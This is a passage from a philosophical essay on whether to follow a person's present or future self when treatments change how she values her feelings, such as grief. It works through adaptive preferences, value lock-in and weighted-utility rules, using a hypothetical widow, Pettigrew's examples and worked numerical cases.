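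She also has to judge one dose at a time. Suppose instead that she can predict what she will choose later. After five doses, she would take the rest, because the five remaining units of happiness outweigh the remaining 40 units of remembrance, which she now values at about 4.7. After four doses, she would stop, because the last six would add 6 units of happiness but take away remembrance she values at about 7.1. After one dose, she can therefore predict that taking the second would lead her to take the third and fourth and then stop. Those three doses would add 3 units of happiness but take away remembrance she values at that point at about 3.4. So a widow with perfect foresight takes the first dose and refuses the second.

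The example doesn't show that the woman is worse off after ten doses. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, the same numbers fit a more welcome change, such as a snob gaining a friend at each step and caring less and less about his social standing.

The widow's case shows a danger for any extrapolation that allows only the changes of feeling that a person wants. If each dose requires the approval of the widow as she is by then, the extrapolation will go through all ten, but if each requires the approval of the woman she was at the start, it will stop after one or two. Yudkowsky's suggestion to track the growing distance from the starting person is a step toward the second, stricter method. But that method would also keep the snob from changing, unless he already wished he were less of a snob.

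### Sequences that do not go in circles

Economists have a similar problem. They usually judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but the economy also shapes those preferences. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the rod can still be useful if we know how it changes.

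His theory is about people whose preferences depend on what they have consumed. It uses three definitions.

- *Induced preferences* are the preferences a person settles into after living with the same situation for long enough.
- Preferences are *adaptive* if a person who prefers B to A while used to A also prefers B to A once used to B.
- An *improving sequence* is a finite series of situations in which a person used to each one prefers the next.

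For example, if someone living in Berlin would rather live in Paris, and her preferences are adaptive, she will still prefer Paris after she moves there. This is a more technical idea than Elster's sour grapes. Even someone whose tastes never change meets the definition.

Von Weizsäcker proves that if preferences are adaptive and meet three further conditions, no improving sequence returns to its starting point. The first condition is continuity, which means that a sufficiently small change in the options or in the person's preferences doesn't reverse a clear preference. The second is that more of everything is always better. The third, regularity, restricts how one person's different sets of preferences can relate to each other.

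He gives a simple proof for a special case. Let *U(B | A)* be how good situation B is for someone who is used to A, and suppose that people get the most out of any situation once they are used to it. If A, B and C form an improving sequence, then

*U(A | A) < U(B | A) ≤ U(B | B) < U(C | B) ≤ U(C | C)*.

The score rises each time the person moves to something she prefers, and it doesn't fall as she gets used to her choice. So after her first move the score stays above its value at A, which means she can't have returned to A. The general proof is harder because it doesn't assume that we can compare scores across different preferences.

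Adaptive preferences alone do not prevent someone from going in circles. Von Weizsäcker imagines a person with only three options. When used to A, this person ranks B first, then A, then C. When used to B, the order is C, B, A, and when used to C, it is A, C, B. These preferences are adaptive, yet the person would happily go from A to B to C and back to A. The theorem avoids such cases by considering only goods whose amounts can vary smoothly.

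*The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2005) explains the idea behind the result. People with adaptive preferences resist change, but after a change they think less of what they left behind, so it is hard to lead them back by a series of improvements. People with "anti-adaptive" preferences think better of a situation after leaving it, so a series of improvements may return them to where they started. The reluctant poet, who in each state would prefer the other, is one of them. The abstract of *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (von Weizsäcker, 2014) states that improving sequences avoid circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

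The widow's preferences over her ten doses are adaptive by this definition. The doses come in separate steps, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but we can check directly that she never wants to go back. She can therefore get from her first state to her last by a series of improvements, but she can't return that way. Von Weizsäcker suggests that in such a case we might consider the last state superior, even though the person would have refused to jump straight to it.

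This suggestion relies on what he calls the Improvement Axiom, which holds that people would rather begin an improving sequence than stay where they are, even if they know their preferences will change along the way. The economist Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, doubts that this is always true. It seems right for someone learning to enjoy the piano, but not for someone acquiring a taste for alcohol or tobacco. Vanberg also points out that calling the end of the sequence "better" is the economist's judgment, which the person at the beginning doesn't share. A government that accepted this judgment might force people to make the jump, as a parent forces a child to practice the piano. If the widow's doctor accepted it, he could cite the ten doses she would have taken as a reason to override her refusal of the full treatment.

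The theorem rules out circles, but a sequence that never turns back can still lead somewhere the original person would hate. The 2005 paper assumes that a person with a fixed budget eventually settles on the same purchases whatever their initial preferences. Von Weizsäcker later considers what happens without that assumption. People may then settle in a situation that is better than any nearby alternative but worse than a more distant one. He thinks health care may be an example. The British, the Germans and the Swiss each strongly prefer their own system of paying for it, and he suspects that two of the three could do better, though none is likely to switch. Two widows who started on opposite sides of a tipping point could likewise settle in different places.

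### Why nobody goes back

A change can be hard to undo for physical, motivational or social reasons. It is physically irreversible if no available method would restore the earlier state. Germline editing comes close to this, because nearly all the cells of the resulting person are likely to carry the edit. A later generation might edit the gene back, which would produce new people with the old set-point but wouldn't give anyone already alive the childhood they would have had with it.

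Motivational irreversibility means that people could undo a change but don't want to. If someone offered the widow an antidote to all ten doses after she had taken them, she would turn it down, because by the weight she then gave remembrance, she would lose more than she gained. She wouldn't even reverse the tenth dose alone, because the remembrance she regained would be worth less than 0.3 to her.

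Yudkowsky warns about this in his 2009 essay *Changing Emotions*. He calls emotions "among the most dangerous targets of meddling", because after the wrong change "you won't want to change back". He still expects people to outgrow their present emotions eventually, and thinks some changes would be good. But replacing emotions at random would probably make things worse on average, so there must be criteria for telling good changes from bad ones. He ends the essay by asking what those criteria are.

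Yudkowsky's main example is a man who wants to spend a week as a woman, with a woman's brain as well as her body. He thinks this would require a vast rearrangement of the man's brain. He suspects that a sudden change would replace the man with somebody else, but every intermediate brain in a gradual change would have to work as a mind. The new woman might also be unable to make sense of the man's memories, because the circuits that recorded them would be gone. Yudkowsky's tentative solution is to keep the old circuits alongside the new ones, so that she could still understand the person she had been. But she might not want to change back at the end of the week, and he asks why the man's earlier wish to return should bind her.

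A commenter who identified herself as a transgender woman objected that the example treats gendered behavior as wired into the brain at birth, which she thought Yudkowsky had no right to presume. The example isn't needed for the warning about not wanting to change back, but it does suggest another use for the old circuits. If the widow could still return to her old feelings for an hour after treatment, she could compare the two states without relying only on her memory of what she once said about grief.

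*[SEQ RERUN] Changing Emotions*, a later repost, includes a LessWrong wiki summary saying that people should create new emotions only with superintelligent help, "and slowly and conservatively even then". Going slowly gives people time to notice seizures, lost memories and other failures that they would still recognize as failures, but it protects them less against drift. The widow's ten doses are slow and conservative, and she accepts them partly because each one is small.

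A change is socially irreversible when nobody remembers the alternative or other people won't permit a return to it. Suppose everyone in a town took all ten doses two generations ago. An antidote is available, and a young woman is curious about taking it. But she knows of long grief only from old novels, and she has never met anyone who experienced it and could tell her what it is like. Her doctor would probably regard a request for the antidote as a symptom.

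Alexander describes how a society can lose its dissenters one group at a time. In his example, 49 percent of a country are atheists who hate religion, and the rest belong to 51 small faiths with 1 percent each. A Zoroastrian who dislikes Taoists doesn't object when the government proposes to ban them, or when it later proposes to ban the Sikhs and the Jains. By the time it proposes to ban the Zoroastrians, they have too few allies left. People who value sorrow, guilt or religious awe might likewise let treatments remove the feelings the others value, because few of them value all three.

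These obstacles don't always occur together. Doctors can switch off a brain stimulator, but a patient who loves it may never ask them to. Someone whose parents gave her a high set-point through gene editing may wish they hadn't and be unable to change it. Making a treatment reversible, as in a trial period, removes only the physical obstacle.

### How values could last

If people who no longer wanted to go back also held power for a very long time, their values could shape everyone else's future. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that this would be technically possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do all the work an institution needs to survive. An institution run by such AI could store detailed copies of its founding values and follow them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They mainly claim that this is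 feasible, not that it is likely. For example, they think it possible that almost nobody would build an institution they couldn't later change.

Their method for preventing drift resembles Gandhi's fence. Whenever the institution faced a new or important question, it could start a fresh copy of an AI system, or of a human mind stored in a computer, that still had the original values. The copy would learn only what it needed to judge the question. The institution could brief several copies differently, to check that the answer didn't depend on the briefing, and then let them discuss it. A stored copy of the widow could judge each dose by the original weight of 0.5, however many the living widow had taken. But the method would work equally well for the woman who has taken ten doses, who could use it to protect her contentment against any return of grief.

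Finnveden and colleagues therefore see stability both as a danger and as something humane values may need to survive. An institution that feared new ideas might even stop all reasoning that could change its values, which would halt progress in philosophy.

In a comment on the paper, Wei Dai doubts that this would be enough. He imagines a civilization that has permanently committed itself to maximizing pleasure. An AI finds what looks like a good argument for a new design of "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. The argument seems good only because of a flaw in the AI's reasoning, and the new design produces something other than pleasure. The civilization would then drift away from its goal while believing it was pursuing that goal more efficiently. Finnveden broadly agrees that this is an open problem for any civilization that wants to keep thinking.

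The philosopher William MacAskill gives self-modification a larger role in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He is responding to the view that, unless humanity goes extinct, the effects of what we do now will fade over the very long run. He prefers the term "path-dependence" to "lock-in" because lock-in suggests a state that nobody could leave. Some of the cases that worry him most involve motivational irreversibility on the scale of a civilization, where the people in power could change their views and their society but won't.

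Today, people can change their own beliefs and preferences only clumsily, for example by finding new friends, meditating or taking drugs. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, first as minds running on computers and perhaps later as biological people. A religious zealot might make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind. A political extremist might make herself permanently loyal to a party to prove her devotion. Ordinary people might face strong social pressure to give themselves an unshakable horror of whatever views their community condemned.

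People could deliberately make a preference self-endorsing. In MacAskill's example, a person chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and also to want to keep that preference. MacAskill adds that even if people don't deliberately lock in a preference, their final values could depend heavily on their first few choices about how to change themselves.

Parents may also be able to choose their children's preferences. MacAskill points out that a dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens designed never to rebel. He also considers the idea that moral progress happens partly because old people die and young people grow up with different views. If each generation could make sure the next shared its views, that source of progress might disappear, even without a dictator.

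A short hold on power could be enough to start this process. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He isn't confident that the technologies he describes will arrive in our lifetimes. But he estimates, from personal judgment rather than a model, that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

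In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson criticizes an earlier version of MacAskill's view, which appeared in the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Hanson argues that living forever doesn't make anyone's values stable. Cities, nations and firms can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age as people do, but it also changes and decays. Hanson can easily imagine a world of competing immortal beings, none able to impose its values on the rest. He thinks values would last forever only if one power kept its values stable and also took over the world, and he doubts that AI will develop in the sudden way this seems to require.

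Hanson's examples are less troubling for the 2025 essay's argument about self-modification, because cities and firms mostly haven't tried to make their values permanent, whereas the zealot does so deliberately. But Hanson's point about competition still applies. A zealot with unshakable beliefs and no power mainly affects his family, and MacAskill himself says that strong self-modification is worrying when the people who choose it will have power for a very long time.

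### What a ban would preserve

A government could try to prevent drift by banning any treatment that changes how much people value their feelings. This would stop the doses from changing how much weight the widow gives to remembrance. It would also keep everyone near today's set-points, including people who would have chosen differently after long thought. Pearce's complaint about Neanderthals locking in their own mediocrity has some force, because a permanent ban would protect present values whether or not they were worth keeping.

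A ban might also become more popular the longer it lasted. If von Weizsäcker is right that people come to prefer what they are used to, those who grew up under the ban would see less and less reason to lift it. He thinks a society run entirely by majority vote would stagnate for this reason. His remedy is to let entrepreneurs sell things that most people would have rejected in advance but come to like once they have them. This could free people from a bad habit of mind, but a company would sell the widow her second dose in the same way.

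Enforcing a ban brings another risk, because people could travel to clinics abroad and an effective ban might have to cover the whole world. Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to limit competition between values could itself cause the lock-in that MacAskill fears. MacAskill acknowledges part of this difficulty in his 2022 book. He calls it the lock-in paradox, because preventing a more thorough lock-in requires locking in some institutions and ideas. Hanson replies that MacAskill underestimates how dangerous those institutions would be.

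People's values would still change under a ban, however, because they would still argue, read novels, lose their faith and disagree with their parents. A ban on designing children's preferences would even protect the disagreement between generations that MacAskill thinks moral progress may need. Lifting a ban is physically easy, whereas a germline change may be impossible to reverse for the people who have it. That favors waiting, although delay also does irreversible harm to people who suffer in the meantime.

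The case for waiting is much stronger if the ban really is temporary. Officials who could renew a ten-year ban might find good reasons to extend it to twenty years and then to forty. By then, most voters would have grown up with it. A ban could become permanent this way even if nobody had voted for a permanent one.

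## Rules for deciding when the two selves disagree

A ban on treatments that alter feeling settles the disagreement between the widow and her treated self by preventing the treated self from existing. People who want neither a ban nor unrestricted access need a rule for choosing which self to follow, and there are at least five candidates.

1. *Fixed affect:* ask the person as she feels now, with more knowledge and time, and act on her answer.
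2. *Every earlier self:* allow a change only if each self so far approves both the step and where it leads.
3. *Warnings first:* let distant future selves stop things more easily than they can start them.
4. *Forced return:* make the change temporary, bring the person back with her memories, and then ask her.
5. *Weighted scores:* have each self score the options, and take a weighted average.

### Fixed affect

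The best reason to ask the widow before the treatment is that it can't yet have influenced her answer. The usual objection is that people's present tastes are a poor guide to their later lives. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. He would love the rides now but probably won't at ninety. Yet if we counted only his present taste for rides, he should pay.

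Erik's case is easy to resolve. He goes to theme parks to enjoy himself, and by that standard a roller coaster at ninety is a waste of £50. His present values give a sensible answer once we describe them properly, as do those of anyone who ultimately wants whatever will please them later. But the widow wants to miss her husband, even though a later self might be happier not missing him.

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign an agreement that will send 10 percent of his pension payments to charity once he retires. He likes the idea, but he expects that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children, and he can't reverse the decision. Judged by his present values, he should sign. Some people will admire him for it, and others will think he is giving away his older self's money. The widow's refusal is less serious because she can still have the treatment next year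 if she changes her mind.

The rule does worst when the present self is ill. Martin, who is severely depressed, might think for a year with every relevant fact and still conclude that nothing is worth doing. If he therefore refused an antidepressant, his recovered self, who could have spent thirty years gardening, would have had no say. Pettigrew makes a similar point about groups, whose members could fairly complain if the person deciding for them used only his own values.

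### Every earlier self

Requiring the approval of every earlier self is much the same as asking the present self when there is only one change, but it makes a difference when there are several. In the ten-dose example, the widow's original self would have a vote on every dose. The third dose adds one unit of happiness but takes away remembrance that she originally valued at 1.5 units, so she would veto it, and the series would stop after the second dose at the latest.

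This still leaves room for people to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. He wants to stay serious but to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does. If he spends more time with her, his preferences will gradually come to match hers. Giang approves of each step and of ending up like Gail, and his later selves presumably will too. If he then began to turn into someone who couldn't be serious at a funeral, the original Giang's objection would stop him.

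Giang can approve of where he is going because he has met Gail. Someone who proposes to raise people's set-points by five points and then see what they want next hasn't said where those people will end up, so their earlier selves would have to approve or refuse a guess.

Each step also adds another self with a veto. Suppose a change is good, and each earlier self has a 90 percent chance of recognizing this. If their judgments were independent, the chance that all ten of ten selves would approve would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and for twenty selves it would be about 12 percent. The selves of one person usually agree more often than independent judges would, so the actual chances are higher. But in a long enough series, at least one self will probably object to almost any change.

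Changes that have already happened are harder still. None of Martin's earlier selves approved of his becoming depressed, so if the rule covers illness, his doctor could treat the healthy man of five years ago as the last legitimate version and try to restore him. That seems right. But the widow's twin, whom the hospital treated by mistake, didn't approve of her change either, so by the same reasoning the hospital should restore her grief even though she begs it not to.

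Few people would do that to her. A defender could say the rule covers only which changes to make, not which to undo, but then it doesn't help Martin. Or we could say that his depression is harmful and her contentment isn't. That may be true, but it is a judgment about which feelings people should have, and the rule was meant to work without one.

### Warnings first

Yudkowsky's cheesecake example illustrates the asymmetry he wanted in CEV. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

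He applies a similar idea to groups. An AI should need less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. If people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

It makes sense to give warnings more weight than recommendations because a mistaken warning usually does less harm. People who heed one lose only one option, while people who follow a mistaken recommendation may lose everything except the thing recommended.

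Unfortunately, a recommendation is easy to reword as a warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recommendation loses half its force with each unit of distance from the original self, while a warning loses only a tenth. The treated widow is three units away and favors the treatment with a strength of 8 points. The original widow, at no distance, objects with a strength of 2. The treated widow's view counts for only 1 point as a recommendation, but if she rewords it as a warning against refusing the treatment, it counts for about 5.8 and outweighs the objection.

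- If the treated widow's message is "Give her the treatment", it counts for 8 × 0.5³ = 1, and the original widow wins.
- If the message is "Don't leave her to grieve", it counts for 8 × 0.9³ ≈ 5.8, and the treated widow wins.

Yudkowsky's remark about narrow futures suggests asking which options each request would leave open. The widow can still have the treatment later if she goes without it now, but once treated she will never want her grief back. The treated widow's message is therefore a recommendation, however she words it.

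This remedy fails when waiting also closes off options. A man dying in agony this week can't wait until next year to decide whether he wants relief. When he says "don't let this happen," that counts fully as a warning. An AI that relies mainly on warnings will also get none from people whose treatment took away their capacity for regret.

### Forced return

Yudkowsky worried that people whose emotions were altered might not want to change back. One reply is to reverse the change automatically. The widow would have the treatment for, say, a month, and then a mechanism she couldn't tamper with would end it. Her old feelings would return, and she would keep her memories of the month as far as possible. The doctor would wait until then to ask whether she wanted to keep her old feelings or go back to the treated state for good.

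This trial is appealing because the restored widow could approve or disapprove, whereas her treated self was certain to approve. Suppose the restored widow has a 70 percent chance of approving if the treatment is good for her and a 30 percent chance if it is bad. If the odds that it is good were even beforehand, her approval would raise them to 7 to 3.

The restored widow, though, is probably not the same judge who went in. If the doctor reversed every effect of the month, including her memories, she would know no more than before, and the trial would be useless. Some effects therefore have to remain, and they may include more than knowledge. After a month of sleeping well, she might find her grief heavier than ever by contrast. She might miss the treatment as a former smoker misses cigarettes. If so, she might be 90 percent likely to approve of the treatment whether it was good or bad, and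 we would again learn nothing from her answer.

She could also be biased the other way. Perhaps she forgot her husband's birthday during the month, and now clings to her grief out of guilt. Or her memories may be hard to interpret. She might remember laughing at dinner on the anniversary of his death, but not why that had seemed all right.

Suppose one of two grieving twins has been treated so that she feels content, and the other has not. A doctor could give each sister the other's state for a month, return her to her original state, and ask which she prefers. If both preferred contentment, that would be fairly good evidence for the treatment, and if both preferred grief, it would be evidence against it. If each preferred her original state, we would suspect that people simply favor whatever state they are in when asked. If each preferred the other state, the contrast between the two might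 be distorting their answers. Two sisters are too few to settle anything, but a larger trial could use the same design.

The clinic would also have to carry out the return on the last day of the month, imposing grief on a happy and competent woman who objected to it. She agreed to this beforehand, but whether her earlier self can bind her is part of the dispute.

Most people could probably accept that for a month. A longer trial would be more informative, because people may take years to learn to want what they enjoy, but going back would also be crueler. After twenty years, she might have a second husband who had never known her to grieve. Nobody could try a germline edit this way.

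### Weighted scores

All four rules so far let one party make the final decision, but Pettigrew would have the selves share it. He came to the subject after struggling for more than a decade with whether to adopt a child. He knew he might come to value being a parent more than the time with friends he would lose, and he didn't know which set of values to use.

He answers that a person should decide as if on behalf of a group of their past, present and future selves. The present self, which happens to be in charge, can use its own beliefs about what will happen, because all the selves want to get the facts right. But it should average the selves' *utilities*, the numbers that represent how strongly each self values an outcome.

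Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can become either a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and will then value police work at 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change. If we ignore her past selves and give her present self weight α and her future self weight 1 − α, police work scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation scores 5. She should then join the police if α is less than 5/7.

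The best defense of this rule is that the future self has to live with the decision. Pettigrew briefly summarizes his view in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021). He compares the choice to politics, where someone can reasonably vote against their own narrow interests for the sake of the people they live with. He thinks that future selves must get some weight, and that past selves may be owed some if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Beyond that, he leaves the weights open.

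Pettigrew has also used the account to assess nudges, ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to choose one option. A natural test of a nudge is whether the person later judges it legitimate. Pettigrew takes up an objection to this test by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that some people will approve only because the nudge changed their values. Averaging is one way to give the changed person's judgment some weight without letting it alone decide the matter.

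For the widow, we can use the invented scores from earlier, in which the original self gives staying a 6 and the treatment a 4, and the modified self gives them a 1 and a 9. Let *w* be the weight on the original self and 1 − *w* the weight on the modified self. Then

*stay = 6w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 5w*,

*modify = 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w*.

Staying is the better choice only if *w* is greater than 0.8, so the widow should take the treatment even if she gives her present self three times the weight of her future self.

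Now rescale each self's scores so that its less preferred option gets 0 and its more preferred option gets 1. Neither woman's preferences change, but staying now scores *w* and the treatment scores 1 − *w*, so staying wins if *w* is greater than 0.5.

Pettigrew's own formula gives yet another set of thresholds, because it scores each outcome using only the selves who exist in it. If the widow stays as she is, the modified self never exists, so staying scores 6 whatever the weights. The treatment still scores 9 − 5*w*. The table shows when staying scores higher.

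| Who scores the options | Original scores | Each self rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both selves score both options | *w* above 0.8 | *w* above 0.5 |
| Only selves who exist in an outcome score it | *w* above 0.6 | Any *w* above 0 |

A widow who set *w* at 0.7 should have the treatment by the top left entry and refuse it by the other three.

### The scale and the strength of feeling

When both selves score both options, the threshold depends only on how strongly each prefers its own choice. Let *O* be the number of points by which the original self prefers staying, and *M* the number by which the modified self prefers the treatment. Staying wins if

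*w > M / (M + O)*.

For the widow, *O* is 2 and *M* is 8, so the threshold is 0.8. If the drug also made all her preferences twice as strong, *M* would be 16 and the threshold would rise to about 0.89. If it made her placid, so that *M* was only 1, the threshold would fall to about 0.33. A company that wanted its drug to pass this test could therefore add something that strengthened people's preferences.

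Rescaling removes that advantage, but it gives the same influence to a woman who would risk her life to keep her grief and a woman who mildly prefers to be rid of it. When a treatment changes how intensely people feel, no scale is neutral by default, because the original scale counts the change as a reason and the rescaled one ignores it.

Pettigrew measures the strength of a desire by the risks a person would take to satisfy it. Suppose we give the widow's worst possible outcome 0 and her best 10. If she is indifferent between staying as she is and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best outcome and a 40 percent chance of the worst, then staying is worth 6 to her. We can measure her modified self's desires the same way, but this doesn't tell us whether 6 points for one self are worth as much as 6 points for the other. If both scales run from 0 to 10, we are assuming that the worst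 outcome is equally bad for both selves and the best equally good.

Pettigrew rejects that assumption. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of worse tortures. Each one becomes the new bottom of Michael's scale and moves everything else up, so a lemon ice cream becomes more valuable to him. Kimmy keeps imagining more wonderful lives, so her ice cream loses value. Neither result is believable. The same objection applies to the threshold of 0.5, and to the widow's threshold of 0.8 if her scores came from scales fixed in this way.

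Pettigrew considers several ways to compare two selves on one scale. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that a single judge could imagine being each person in turn and compare, for example, being Ben with one outcome and being Camille with another. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this for a future self whose values are very different. In the widow's case, the judge's own mood could also affect the comparison.

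Another approach is to look for something whose value stays the same. Aneri might say that police work hasn't changed how much she values chocolate ice cream. But a complete description of any outcome includes her job, and she now values being a police officer more, so she can mean at most that the *difference* between chocolate and vanilla is the same as before. That fixes the size of a point on her scale but not where zero is. A higher set-point could change even this difference, because it might make chocolate more enjoyable relative to vanilla.

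The result of Pettigrew's formula depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. Suppose the treatment raised both of the modified self's scores by 80 points. This would make no difference under a rule where both selves score both options, but in his formula the modified self scores only the treatment, which she now gives 89. Staying then wins only if *w* is above about 0.98. His utilities measure desire, not pleasure, so an increase of 80 in hedonic tone needn't raise them by 80. But it might raise them a lot if Pearce is right that pleasure makes things feel meaningful.

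Pettigrew's own solution is to match intervals. Aneri might judge that she values police work with chocolate ice cream more than she used to, by exactly as much as she used to prefer one flavor to another. Two such judgments are enough to fix both the zero and the size of a point. He thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make them. That may be true of Aneri, whose feelings work as they always did, but the treated widow would have to compare a difference she now feels vividly with one she only remembers feeling, and the treatment might have altered her sense of how large either one is.

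### Bykvist's problem

A person could avoid weights by choosing the life she would prefer if she led it. The philosopher Krister Bykvist, in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), shows why this rule is unstable. Suppose she is deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will prefer being single, and if she stays single, she will prefer being married, so neither life satisfies the rule.

Pettigrew describes a similar case, in which Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would think her book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards, know the book would have met them, and wish she had written it. The widow has the opposite difficulty, since she would approve of either choice. In all these cases, the choice changes the standard for judging it.

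Bykvist's solution is to count only how a person would feel about each life while leading it. For the widow, we could then compare the original self's 6 for staying with the modified self's 9 for the treatment, which favors the treatment. This standard is stable because both numbers are the same whichever life she chooses. We also don't have to ask a contented woman to score a grief she doesn't have.

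But the result depends on whether the 6 and the 9 are on the same scale. If we rescale each self's scores to run from 0 to 1, both lives get a 1 and the widow has no reason to prefer either. If we don't, we favor whichever self feels more strongly. Harman's example of Mary is a reason not to do that. Mary would love a fifth child if she had one, but she has good reason not to have one.

### Three proposals

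The five rules agree more often about some changes of feeling than about others. Consider three proposals, using Pearce's illustrative scale.

- *Ending extreme suffering:* nobody's hedonic tone can fall below −8, and everything else stays the same. A bereaved parent could still be at −7.
- *Raising the set-point:* moods vary between +70 and +100 and still respond to events.
- *Uniform bliss:* everyone stays at +100 whatever happens.

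In the forum posts that HedWeb collects, Pearce wonders whether different kinds of utilitarians could agree on a plan for the cosmos. Negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering, would accept very different futures as long as nobody created more experience below hedonic zero. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would probably insist on filling the surrounding galaxies with pleasure-producing hedonium. Most negative and preference utilitarians wouldn't mind, though Pearce asks whether this is too optimistic.

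His compromise avoids the conflict between two selves because it would create bliss in matter that has no wishes to override. The table covers people who already exist. It gives each rule's likely verdict for a typical adult deciding about herself, with an asterisk where the verdict depends on facts nobody has established.

| Rule | Ending extreme suffering | Raising the set-point | Uniform bliss |
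|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed affect | Yes | Depends* | No |
| Every earlier self | Yes | Small rises, perhaps* | No |
| Warnings first | Yes | Depends* | No |
| Forced return | Yes | Depends* | Depends* |
| Weighted scores | Yes | Depends on weights and scale* | Depends on weights and scale* |

All five rules favor ending extreme suffering because the selves barely disagree about it. The widow wants to miss her husband, but neither she nor her treated self wants to be in agony. If both selves want extreme suffering to end, no choice of weights can reverse the result. The people who most need this are alive now, so their warnings aren't weakened by distance. Cluster headaches are extremely painful and come in attacks, so people who have them have in effect already made the forced return many times. A doctor can ask them what they want between attacks, when they remember the pain but aren't desperate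 enough to agree to anything.

These verdicts assume that a treatment could remove the worst feelings and leave the others alone. A treatment that dulled every feeling would be a different proposal. Some people would also refuse the treatment, such as a father who thinks losing a child ought to be unbearable. And someone who had never been below −8 might come to find −7 intolerable and ask for a higher floor. Requiring every earlier self's approval is the most direct protection against that, since the earlier selves who agreed to −8 would also have to approve the higher floor.

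Under fixed affect, whether to raise the set-point depends on what people would want after thinking about it for much longer than they could in any survey. If every earlier self must approve, a person at +1 might agree to +3, because she has had days like that and can imagine a life of them. She can't approve of +90 in the same way. Under warnings first, the strongest support for raising the set-point would come from distant selves whose lives she can't imagine, so that support would count for little as a recommendation. The recalibrated selves might also warn her against staying at +1, and someone would have to decide whether that counted as a warning.

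A forced return could provide the missing evidence, but nobody has the technology to run the trial. The weighted scores depend partly on how much recalibration strengthens people's preferences as well as changing their moods. If the modified widow's preference grew by half, in line with Pearce's illustrative ranges, *M* would rise from 8 to 12 and the threshold from 0.8 to about 0.86.

Uniform bliss fails under the first three rules. Most people don't want it now, and their refusal is final under fixed affect and under the rule that every earlier self must approve. Under warnings first, it would need overwhelming support because it is a single point on the scale, about the narrowest future anyone could choose.

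It might do better under forced return, though perhaps for a bad reason. Someone brought back after a month at +100 might be as desperate to return to that state as the rats in Pearce's example are to press their lever. As with the bliss machines, we couldn't tell from her answer whether she had discovered something about the state's value or merely craved it.

The weighted scores could give almost any result, depending on how we scale them. If strength of feeling counts, and the blissful self prefers her state by 1,000 points while the original self objects by 10, the original self would need about 99 percent of the weight to prevail. If we rescale both selves' scores to the same range, she would need just over half. But Pettigrew's method measures a desire by the risks a person would take to satisfy it. A blissful self who felt equally wonderful whatever happened might not care enough about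 any outcome to take a risk for it, in which case we would have no score for her.
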